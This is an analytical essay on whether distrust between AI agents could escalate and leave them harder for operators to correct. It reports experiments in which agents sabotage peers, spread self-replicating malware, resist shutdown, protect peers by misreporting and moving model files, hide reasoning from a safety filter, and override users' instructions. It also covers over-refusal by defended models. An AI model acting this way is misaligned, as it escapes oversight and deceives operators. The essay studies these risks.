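Li and colleagues added DynaTrust to AutoGen and three similar frameworks and tested it with five models on a mix of ordinary coding tasks and harmful prompts. They compared it with a strict rule that isolated an agent after a single failed check. The strict rule stopped 94.8% of attacks, but it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks and reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the group completed from 85.4% to 66.5%. DynaTrust stopped 92.4% of attacks, wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks and left completion almost unchanged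 at 84.9%. Jury votes without DynaTrust's other components wrongly flagged 10–22% of harmless tasks.

Waiting longer to exclude an agent also gives a malicious one more time to act. In a trial of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, the system didn't remove the sleeper agent until turn 69.

These false-alarm rates are shares of harmless tasks. Li and colleagues don't report how many healthy agents the system cut off, but the formula allows a rough estimate of when it would cut one off. With the same penalty of ten, a healthy agent that draws a false alarm in 2.2% of its exchanges will settle at a trust score of about 0.82, well above the limit. At 22%, it will settle at about 0.26 and eventually be cut off. The score settles below the limit once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 19%.

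This could affect the loop, because if jurors mistook hardening for malice, they would raise more false alarms about a hardened agent, and it might cross the limit even though it was as sound as before. Li and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't describe a cap on how many agents the system may remove at once, a safeguard common in server clusters.

### Isolating the agent or checking the claim

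Another approach is to check a peer's claims against an outside source, without judging whether the peer is trustworthy. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared the two approaches on 1,317 factual questions. Six agents discussed each question for five rounds while an attack introduced false claims. Without any defence, 11.8% of the group's claims were false. Isolating agents that made too many false claims lowered this to 10.4%, and reducing their weight lowered it to 9.7%. Outside verification alone lowered it to 8.9%, and all three defences together to 7.2%.

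Verification may do better because it removes the false claim and keeps the agent, which may be right about other things. Jamshidi's test of different isolation limits points the same way:

| Share of false claims that triggers isolation | Agents disabled, out of six | False claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.92 | 6.1% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 1.21 | 7.2% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 0.66 | 8.9% | 85.4% |
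| 40% | 0.31 | 10.4% | 83.9% |

The strictest limit allowed the fewest false claims, but the group answered less accurately than it did with the 20% limit, apparently because it had lost too many useful members. Jamshidi doesn't report how many of the disabled agents were healthy.

Some of those exclusions could result from the checker's mistakes, because its verdicts also determine which agents the system isolates. Human reviewers examined 1,000 of its verdicts and found a false-positive rate of 4.1%, which may mean that it marks 4.1% of accurate claims as false. The agents made roughly three claims per answer, so if that reading is right, about 12% of entirely accurate answers would have at least one claim wrongly marked false. One such mistake would give an agent an apparent error rate of 33%, well over the 20% limit.

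Outside verification also creates a single point of failure. When Jamshidi randomly reversed 30% of the checker's verdicts, the share of false claims rose to 11.9%, and the whole defence gave no benefit. The differences between the methods are only approximate, because some of the study's tables are inconsistent. With all the defences on, the share of false claims is 7.2% in one table and 8.1% in another.

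In all of these designs, a central program or the system's owner does much of the work of noticing a bad agent. The designs show that software can detect such an agent and limit its influence, which makes the first premise plausible for groups that run such software. They provide less evidence about whether an ordinary agent would detect a bad peer by itself.

### When suspicion helps and when it hurts

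Anthropic tested that ability more directly in experiments published in August 2026. In one, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

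Newer models coped better. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the liar lied more often, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Some agents can therefore discount a bad source without being warned. The published results cover the accuracy of decisions but again omit the false-alarm rate, which is how often a listener wrongly doubted an honest scout.

In the other experiment, the opposite mistake led to the wrong answer. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the facts that would have changed the decision. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but those running other models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

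Suppose four agents are choosing a house. All of them know that one option is cheap and close to a station, but only one agent knows that its foundations are cracked. The other three cannot confirm that agent's claim, and its conclusion contradicts theirs, so to them it looks much like the lying scout. If they become more suspicious, they will be better protected against a liar but also more likely to ignore the warning about the foundations.

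Making an agent more or less suspicious in general therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Better judgement can reduce both, as Mythos 5's results suggest, and so can better evidence. Suspicion is safest where several agents can observe the same thing, because a false report will then conflict with true ones, and it does the most harm where only one agent can observe it.

Anthropic's researchers argue that trust should depend on the circumstances, as it does in human institutions. A court, for example, discounts testimony from people with something to gain but still protects a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions and often have no lasting reputation.

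The surveillance drones would face the same difficulty. The first drone's neighbours had good reason to doubt its report of vehicles on a road they could see was empty. But if it had reported vehicles behind a ridge that only it could see over, the same distrust might have led them to discard the mission's most important sighting.

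## How defensive responses escalate between agents

The loop's second premise is that agents respond defensively to a peer they suspect. A drone that only discards one doubtful sighting probably won't alarm anyone, so the loop can continue only if some responses are stronger. Responses can escalate even if no agent is hostile, for reasons that political scientists worked out by studying states.

### Why sensible precautions can produce a conflict

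John Herz introduced the term *security dilemma* in his 1950 article *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups with no higher authority to protect them fear attack, so each gathers power for its own safety. The others can't be sure what that power is for, so they feel less safe and gather more themselves, which alarms the first group. All of them may end up heavily armed and no safer than before, even if none ever wanted to attack.

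Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma gets worse when attack is easier than defence, because striking first is then an advantage. It also gets worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress protects a state without threatening its neighbours, but tanks can be used to attack or defend.

Agents that share a computer may be close to Jervis's worst case, in which attack has the advantage over defence and the two look alike. If two agents both have administrator rights, the one that locks the other out first wins, and a lockout meant to protect its own work looks the same as one meant to sabotage its rival's. By contrast, a drone that quietly compares its neighbour's sightings with its own camera images can protect itself without threatening the neighbour.

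In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how fear alone can start a fight. A householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first.

Unlike states, AI agents usually have an operator who could settle a conflict. How far the security dilemma applies to them therefore depends on whether they consult the operator before they act.

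Sensible steps can also add up to a bad result even when no agent acts out of fear. In another of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. An agent might get more jobs accepted by asking more often than the others, but when they all did so, the system accepted very few.

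### When it pays to harden

Suppose that hardening costs an agent 1 unit, in time spent on checks and in useful messages lost, and that being unguarded against a hostile peer costs it 10. If *p* is the probability that the peer is hostile, the agent expects to lose 10*p* by staying open and 1 by hardening. It should therefore harden whenever

10*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.1.

In the earlier example, a flagged agent had only a 16% chance of being faulty. If faulty agents are as dangerous as hostile ones, that is enough to justify other agents hardening themselves against it as a precaution, even though it is probably healthy.

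This calculation leaves out losses to others. Suppose that each hardened agent also imposes a loss of 3 on its operator, because corrections take longer to get through. With that loss included, hardening is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.4. When *p* is between 0.1 and 0.4, hardening is worthwhile for the agent alone but not for the agent and operator combined. Each agent in a group could therefore calculate correctly for itself and the operator would still be worse off.

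The calculation also assumes that the peer doesn't react. Take two healthy agents, A and B. A thinks there is a 12% chance that B is hostile, so it hardens. B had put the chance that A was hostile at only 5% and was content to stay open. But B now sees A's raised defences, and it believes that 90% of hostile agents would raise them and only 30% of healthy ones. Its new estimate is

P(hostile | hardened) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

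That is over the limit, so B hardens its defences too. If A interprets B's defences in the same way, A's suspicion of B rises from 12% to 29%. Both agents now maintain defences they don't need, and each has more reason to keep them.

The outcome depends heavily on how common B thinks hardening is among healthy agents. If B believed that 60% of them hardened, its suspicion of A would rise only to about 7% and it would stay open. A also makes a mistake by ignoring its own part in B's response. Almost any healthy agent might raise its defences after a peer shuts it out, so the response is very weak evidence about whether B is hostile. An agent can avoid much of the escalation by asking how an innocent peer would behave in the same position.

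### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested whether real agents make this allowance. In each episode, its researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. The copies had to convert an application's server software, which was written in Python and ran on a fourth machine, each into a different programming language. The languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026). The researchers didn't tell the copies about one another, and watched them for four hours. They ran 120 such episodes for each model, and say that behaviour seen in real use inspired the test.

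The agents soon interfered with one another's work. Whichever model they ran on, they quickly assumed this was deliberate and began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals'. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down competing work, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic describes the sabotage as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

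The agents had detected a real anomaly, since the others were undoing their work, but their judgement that these peers were hostile was a false alarm. Each agent's instructions made its behaviour reasonable, and none had set out to harm the others.

Some agents saw that their peers might be innocent and still considered force. One agent running Claude Mythos Preview noted that it could revoke the others' access, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the shared system unusable. This resembles the hardening calculation, except that the agent considered some of the harm to others.

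The researchers sorted the episodes by how they ended. They counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, and as settled by passivity if all but one refused to continue. A truce required every agent to agree to stand down or to decide some other way. The remaining episodes were unsettled when the four hours ran out.

Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 episodes in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were among the dozens that never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

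The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it records only how each episode ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and agreed on a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action sooner and aren't necessarily better at coordinating. A short lockout may do little harm to a software project whose earlier versions still exist, but a surveillance drone that loses contact with its neighbours for as long may miss what it was sent to find.

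### How the agents made peace

Fights tended to end when an agent realised that its rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these episodes, the agents left one another notes in the shared project, apologised for the sabotage and removed the harmful code. They explained what had gone wrong and asked for a person to intervene. An agent running Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had behaved badly.

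These agents had stopped treating interference as evidence of hostility. B would likewise stay open if it expected healthy agents to harden often. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what other agents are thinking and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which escalated furthest, repeatedly failed to consider other agents' goals.

Asking a person can also be the best choice for an agent that cares only about its own losses. Suppose that asking always brings the right answer before any harm is done. The agent loses 0.5 in time whenever it asks, and 1 more from hardening if the peer turns out to be hostile. At a 16% chance of hostility, it can expect to lose 0.66 by asking, 1 by hardening at once and 1.6 by doing nothing. With these losses, asking is the best choice whenever the chance of hostility is between about 6% and 50%.

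Asking a person stops being the best choice if the answer comes too late. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted by TechRadar, points out that agents can make thousands of decisions before a security team notices anything unusual. He also thinks two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. A person can clarify both, but only if the agents wait and someone is available to reply.

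In some truces, the agents made the decision themselves instead of leaving it to people. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents proposed and held a tournament to see which language made the application perform best. The Rust agent looked for metrics that would seem neutral to the other agents but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". After Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their claims to the project and their users' instructions.

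This ended the fight without further damage, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users. A user who had asked for Go would find that three agents had agreed on Rust. The losing agents had treated an agreement with their peers as a reason to drop their instructions. They weren't resisting a correction, because nobody had told them to change course, but the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if their users had then told them to resume. Anthropic sees a conflict between giving agents the autonomy to settle disputes and keeping them under human oversight.

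### An accidental fight at Anthropic

A similar fight had already broken out by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports a case from the company's internal monitoring. Mythos 5 agents were supposed to solve mathematics problems independently, but a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call outside services.

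Many of these agents shut down the agents they were sharing resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some started new copies of their work under disguised names, launched decoys or wrote programs that kept searching for duplicates. Competition for shared resources was apparently enough to cause this behavior, even though the agents' instructions didn't conflict. One agent could solve its problem without preventing another from solving a different one.

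Some agents also misunderstood who was attacking them. The attacker was a peer, but they thought their developer's automated safety filter was reading their reasoning and ending their work when it found certain keywords. They therefore tried to hide their reasoning from the filter by switching to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A false alarm about the safety system sets an agent against the people in charge, whereas a false alarm about a peer can at least be limited to that peer.

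Anthropic found only one such case, calls the behaviour very rare, and doesn't report how the fight ended. The agents ran on the same model that reached a truce in 98% of the later test episodes, so its ability to reach one may depend on the circumstances. An agent that blames a filter has no reason to look for another agent to negotiate with.

### From a dispute over work to a compromised peer

The experiment and the accident support the second premise for agents that actually interfere with one another's work. But the proposed loop starts with a peer that only behaves oddly, as the first drone did. Anthropic's experiment did not test how agents respond to such a peer, and they might well respond more mildly.

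A compromised peer would also make it harder for the agents to stop fighting. Every agent in the experiment had a legitimate task, so the right response was for all of them to stop. If an attacker controls one of eight drones, the other seven have to stop fighting each other while still excluding the compromised one. They can't accept every apology, because the attacker could offer one to regain access. An agent trained to assume good faith might therefore do badly here, even though it would do well in Anthropic's test.

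The groups were also very small, with only three agents, all of them parties to the dispute. The experiment therefore can't show whether two agents' defences would alarm an uninvolved bystander. Larger groups may find it harder to reach a truce that needs everyone's consent. If each agent independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, three agents would reach a truce 73% of the time, eight 43% and twenty 12%. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents influence one another and larger groups could include mediators.

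All three agents in an episode ran on the same model. Copies may understand one another's reasoning more easily, which could ease a conflict, but they may also turn on one another at the same time, which could make it worse. Anthropic saw copies turn on one another in a separate experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another simultaneously, which sharply reduced their rewards. If copies share a threshold for hardening and see the same evidence, they may all harden at the same time.

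Anthropic doesn't report a version in which the agents knew about one another from the start. Such a test could show how much of the fighting came from surprise and how much from conflicting goals. If one sentence about the other agents in the instructions prevented most of the fighting, the second premise would apply mainly to agents that meet unexpectedly, though these would still include many agents belonging to different organisations.

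The published results also stop at Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports less misaligned behaviour overall in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5 on the company's automated audit. That is a little encouraging, but the conflict experiment still needs repeating because its results can change quickly between models, as they did between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

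### Aggression learned through training

In the security dilemma, agents escalate because they fear one another, but they could also escalate because their training has rewarded aggression. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives a hypothetical example in which two states use AI agents for attack and defence in cyberspace. The attacking agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get through more defences, while the defending agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, the two sides could be drawn into a spiral of cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

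The attacker in SIPRI's example is a real enemy, so the conflict can begin without a false alarm, but the defending agent's response is still relevant to the loop. Passive defence, such as blocking traffic, resembles Jervis's fortress. Active defence can mean acting against the other side's systems, which may look like an attack even to a state that had done nothing. Training that rewards an agent only for keeping its own network safe gives it no incentive to distinguish between the two.

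There is some evidence that training can have this effect. Anderson discusses Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

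Because Anthropic removed both kinds of training, the result doesn't show how much of the aggression came from learning to resist hostile agents. Threatening a competitor for profit is also different from shutting out a peer that seems faulty. Still, the case suggests that developers could make agents quicker to fight while trying to make them harder to exploit. Anderson expects that as training pushes agents harder to complete their tasks, smaller mistakes may cause conflicts, even among agents meant to cooperate.

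## Whether a defensive agent becomes harder to correct

The loop's third premise is that an agent which defends itself against a peer also becomes harder for its operator to correct. The fights between Claude agents don't test this, because nobody ordered an agent to stop during them. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo asserts the premise briefly, without arguing for it. It isn't obvious, since a nurse who no longer trusts a colleague's notes will usually still follow the doctor's instructions.

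A defensive agent could become harder to correct in at least three ways. It may have come to distrust the channel through which the correction arrives. When it locks out a peer, it may also remove access that people need. Or it may have become so sure of its own view that it no longer gives the operator's word more weight.

### Corrections that look like attacks

Operators correct an agent by sending it a message, and an agent that suspects a peer has reason to doubt the messages it receives. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Pushback Paradox* that agents often instruct one another through the same "user" role as people do, so a peer's forged order can look identical to an operator's real one.

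Let *f* be the probability that an order to stop is forged. Suppose that ignoring a real order costs 10 and obeying a forged one costs 20. The agent should then obey whenever

10(1 − *f*) > 20*f*, or *f* < 1/3.

Normally the agent might put *f* at 1% and stop at once. After an alarm about a peer, it might put *f* at 40% and hold the order for checking. It is as willing to obey its operator as before, but less sure that the operator sent the order. If real orders always carried a signature that a forger could fake only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a signed order was forged would be less than 0.1% even during the alarm, and the agent could safely obey. The first route therefore depends on whether agents can tell an operator's messages from a peer's.

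Some existing defences are bad at telling such messages apart. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied models trained to reject *prompt injections*, malicious instructions placed in the text a model reads. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The ordinary version of Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After one kind of defensive training, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6%. Across two models, two kinds of training and three exams, the defended models refused the second question in 13–90% of cases, apparently because they had learned to associate attacks with the later part of a prompt.

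The researchers also tested filters that screen a prompt before the model reads it. Two of these flagged 54% and 59% of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override", compared with 14% and 9% of ordinary harmless prompts. Deleting those words from the same prompts lowered the rates by 30 percentage points for one filter and 11 for the other, so the words themselves explain only part of the difference.

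An operator's correction usually comes after the agent has begun its task, and it may well contain a word like "override". A defence that relies on such cues could easily reject the correction. This is an inference, since the prompts in the study were exam questions and other harmless requests, and the two models are much weaker than current ones. The defences in the study were also always on, whereas the loop requires an alarm about a peer to raise them.

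A more capable agent can reason soundly and still reject its real operator. The researcher who emailed Doug and Mira in their owner's name also offered photographs and personal knowledge as proof. Doug refused both, arguing that the sender controlled these methods and would be deciding what counted as evidence. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound but note that it would also leave an owner who really was locked out unable to regain the agents' trust.

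The same two agents provide a counterexample. After Doug warned Mira about another researcher, Mira became warier of that researcher but, if anything, more inclined to consult their owner. Mira could do this because the owner had their own recognisable account, which nobody had questioned.

### Lockouts that also shut people out

An agent that is willing to obey may still cut off its operator's access while defending itself against another agent. Suppose it suspects a peer that uses the same administrator account, so it changes the password. An operator who relies on that account can no longer log in to stop either agent. Blocking a suspect orchestrator would have a similar effect if the operator's orders pass through it. Agents in Anthropic's experiment did revoke one another's access, which would also shut out anyone who depended on the same accounts.

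An agent can cut off the channel its owner uses to control it, even when it isn't in conflict with anyone. Ash wiped its mail set-up in an attempt to protect a secret, but its owner could still reach it in other ways. If email had been the only way, the owner would have lost control of Ash.

The agent that becomes hardest to correct may also be the one that was locked out, rather than the one that imposed the lockout. A drone whose neighbours have cut it off from the radio network receives no orders and keeps flying, as a disobedient drone would. The others may treat its silence as further proof that they were right to cut it off. The loop could then continue even if the drones that raised their defences remained fully obedient.

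When agents lock each other out, the effect on human control depends on what separate access people have kept. If the operator has a separate radio link to each drone, a lockout between drones doesn't reduce the operator's control. The risk is greatest where people and agents share accounts and keys for convenience.

### Beliefs that outweigh the operator's word

Sahoo's paper describes the third route as a separate failure, "belief resistance", in which an agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's authority. In the paper's example, false sensor data convinces three drones that there is a valuable target near a river crossing. The commander tells all three to disregard the target, and two comply. The third, which has collected more of the false evidence, acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, which gives it a score of 0.4 on Sahoo's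 Correction Impact Ratio.

Sahoo chose these figures to illustrate the scheme, and the drone is wrong about a target, not alarmed by a peer. In a defensive cascade, the agent would believe that a peer was hostile, and the correction might be an order to let that peer back in. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of the peer's hostility and thinks the operator judges such cases correctly 80% of the time. After hearing that the peer is healthy, it should still put the chance of hostility at

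P(hostile | operator says healthy) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

An agent that began at 16% would fall below 5%. Strong suspicion can therefore survive a correction that removes mild suspicion.

A corrigible agent would readmit the peer in both cases, because it obeys whether or not it agrees. Sahoo's scheme requires an agent to obey explicit orders even when it disagrees, unless they would break its built-in safety constraints. If one of those constraints forbids taking data from a compromised peer, an agent convinced that the peer is compromised would have a reason to refuse.

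Current agents often make the opposite mistake and accept blame for work that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks. In each task, an agent had correct work, either inherited or its own, and then received a message falsely blaming that work for a later problem. The agent could find records that supported the work, but not the outside fact that would have settled the question, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. The worst-performing model damaged correct work in 60% of its runs.

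One agent recognised that removing a website's certificate setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway and caused an outage. Stronger models often did damage after finding evidence in favour of the work, so ignorance doesn't explain it. Pressure from someone in authority was especially risky.

This is evidence against the third route, because these agents gave up well-supported beliefs when someone merely complained. It also suggests that some falsely accused agents would confess instead of fighting back, which would slow a cascade. But an agent that yields to any accuser isn't corrigible. A check built into the software around the agents reduced the damage by 74%. Any such check must let justified corrections through, or it will produce the resistance that Sahoo describes.

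However, agents damaged inherited work that came with saved evidence less often than work they had just finished themselves. This fits Sahoo's idea that stored evidence makes an agent firmer, but it is only a hint, because the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

### Wary instructions and false memories

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both how well agents resisted an attack and how open they remained to other requests. Seven agents worked in a simulated chemistry laboratory, where they could message one another and run code. One, called Atlas, managed the project, and another was in charge of the laboratory's robot. Once work had begun, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five. The attack succeeded if any agent then ordered a dangerous chemical reaction.

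The researchers tried two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active form. The first was a general safety instruction. The passive form told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active form also told them to stop malicious instructions from spreading. The second was a "vaccine", a false memory placed at the start of an agent's history. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembered receiving a malicious request and refusing it. In the active one, it also remembered warning its colleagues. The memories involved unrelated situations, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an address.

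In separate trials, 5,400 in all, the team gave agents unusual but harmless requests and recorded how often they complied.

| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine gave the best protection. Agents that received it could respond defensively, by refusing a malicious message and warning the others, but they were not measurably less willing than undefended agents to accept odd requests. The instructions gave similar protection but reduced acceptance of odd requests by 26 to 35 points. A general order to be suspicious may make an agent distrust everything it hears, whereas an example of a particular attack may give it a narrower idea of what to refuse.

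This is partial evidence against the third premise, because it shows that agents can become more defensive without becoming less cooperative in general. The results on openness are clearer than those on protection. Each protection figure comes from 180 runs. The passive vaccine's advantage over no defence was 12 runs, which could be chance, while the active vaccine's was 24, which chance is unlikely to explain. The averages also hide differences between models. GPT-4o mini resisted only half of the attacks without a defence and did no better with the passive vaccine.

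The evidence is partial mainly because it covers how agents respond to unusual requests rather than to corrections. An agent may accept an unusual request and still refuse to abandon its main task. The vaccines were also in place from the start, so nobody compared the same agent before and after it became suspicious of a peer, and all the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

In the full version of *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, each type of vaccine used two false memories, and in one of them the agent doubts a message from a sender called "Human". Vaccinated agents still accepted harmless requests at a high rate, but an agent with that memory might be slower to obey a person who told it to stop. The experiment did not include such an order.

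### Protecting a peer from shutdown

Agents can also resist people because they side with a peer. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each run gave one agent an ordinary job, such as grading another agent's work or clearing files from a server. If the first agent did the job properly, the other would be shut down or lose its model files.

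The agent had a record of its past dealings with this peer. According to *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, the record gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, who led the original research, says the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer. Agents learned of the relationship from documents they came across during the task.

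All eight models sometimes protected the peer by misreporting its performance, interfering with the shutdown process, behaving properly only when they thought someone was watching, or moving its model files elsewhere. They did so more often for cooperative peers, and the rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. The different trust scores served as a control and show that the agents were responding partly to the relationship. The relationship can't be the whole explanation, because agents also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

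The replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, it also got different results, possibly because Google had changed the model. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT 5.2. Any single rate is therefore a poor predictor of what an agent will do elsewhere.

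Another criticism concerns why the models protected other agents. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the original researchers as suggesting either an aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the person about as often. This counts against a special loyalty to other AI systems. It fits better with the explanation in Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) that models trained not to cause harm may treat deleting a working AI "partner" as harm.

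Whatever its cause, this resistance to correction arises differently from the kind the loop requires, because a protective agent resists its operator for a peer's sake, while a defensive agent treats the peer as a threat. Alarm should weaken protective resistance, since agents were less protective of peers they distrusted. If the operator ordered the drones to help ground the compromised one, those that suspected it would probably be the most willing. Protective agents may also be reluctant to report a peer's faults, which would make it harder for a cascade to start.

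Potter and colleagues found that models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present, which does bear on the third premise. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang compared shutdown decisions with and without information about a peer. With that information, self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. The effect isn't universal, since Yang found three types of behaviour across the four models tested, and one was full compliance. Still, an agent may become harder to correct just because it has peers, before any of them has done anything suspicious.

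### Training agents to resist exploitation

In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published Anderson's warning that training agents to resist exploitation may make them less corrigible, but the warning is a conjecture. In Vending-Bench Arena, the agent was aggressive toward business rivals and customers, which doesn't show whether an operator could have stopped it.

A defensive agent could plausibly become harder to correct, because exploitation and correction both involve someone else changing what the agent does. If training rewards an agent for keeping its plan whenever another party tries to change it, and operators never appear in that training, nothing teaches the agent to make an exception for them. Training that includes real corrections alongside attempts at exploitation might teach it the difference.

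Bühler and colleagues measured the two properties separately in twelve models, using a game with marshmallows as the reward. In one version, the model could take one marshmallow at any time or wait until the end for two, and it counted as exploitable if it obeyed a user's order to take one immediately. In the other version, taking a marshmallow early started a steady supply worth far more than the three the model would get by waiting, and it counted as stoppable if it obeyed the user's order to wait. Each model played each version 20 times.

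Seven models mostly obeyed both orders, so people could stop them but also exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted both. It ignored the order to wait in 19 of 20 games, and in 11 of those it called the order a test or an attempt at manipulation. That is close to the first route, since the model mistook a real instruction for an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 always refused the exploitative order and always obeyed the order to wait.

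The results for these two models seem to contradict a strict trade-off between resisting exploitation and accepting correction, but they may only reflect a tendency to wait. Opus 4.7 became stoppable within one release and remained as hard to exploit as Opus 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 waited in every game of both versions, and every game included an order. Without games that had no order, the experiment can't show whether the models were following the order or would have waited anyway.

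The game also had no peers, no tools and no alarm, and the model lost only imaginary marshmallows by obeying the order to wait. The game shows that researchers can measure exploitability and stoppability separately, but it doesn't show how training against hostile agents affects either. A direct test of Anderson's conjecture would give the same operator corrections to two copies of one model, only one of which had received that training, and compare their responses.

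### The missing experiment

To test the third premise, researchers would measure how an agent responds to authenticated corrections from its operator before and after an alarm about a peer. None of these studies did this. The agent would need a task, a peer, and a way to confirm that an order came from its operator. The peer would behave normally in some runs and start sending false data in others. The researchers would then issue the same corrections in both cases and record whether the agent obeyed, how completely, and how quickly.

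Some runs should have no peer, because Yang's results suggest that a peer's presence alone can increase resistance. Others should have an alarm unrelated to the peer, such as a failing sensor, in case any disturbance makes the agent slower to obey. The researchers should also send some forged corrections, because otherwise an agent that obeyed every message would appear perfectly corrigible.

Varying the correction would help identify which route made the agent harder to correct. If the agent obeys orders on a private channel but not on the one it shares with the peer, the likely cause is distrust of the shared channel. If it accepts an order but no longer has the access to carry it out, or the operator can't reach it at all, the cause is a lockout. If it stops when told to but refuses to readmit the peer, it is probably giving its own beliefs about the peer more weight than the operator's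 word.

The experiment would not need to be large. Researchers would need roughly 140 runs in each condition to detect a fall in obedience from 98% to 90% with the usual statistical standards. A smaller fall could still matter in a large group, but detecting a fall from 98% to 96% would take over 1,100 runs in each condition.

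## When the loop grows and when it dies out

The fourth premise of cascade severance is that hardening spreads from one agent to others and grows. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo gives no condition for this growth, but hardening can also fade. If ten hardened agents cause only four more to harden, and those four cause one or two, the spread will soon stop.

### How many agents follow the first

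The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of other agents that one hardened agent causes to harden. In a simple model, R is the product of the number of peers that observe the hardened agent, the chance that it looks anomalous to one of them, the chance that this observer flags it as faulty or hostile, and the chance that the observer then hardens. Nobody has measured these quantities in AI agents, so the values below are illustrative.

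Suppose that one of eight drones has hardened and the other seven can all observe it. With chances of 50%, 60% and 50%,

R = 7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.05.

Each hardened drone then causes slightly more than one other to harden, and the process can grow. Small changes to the set-up lower R a great deal:

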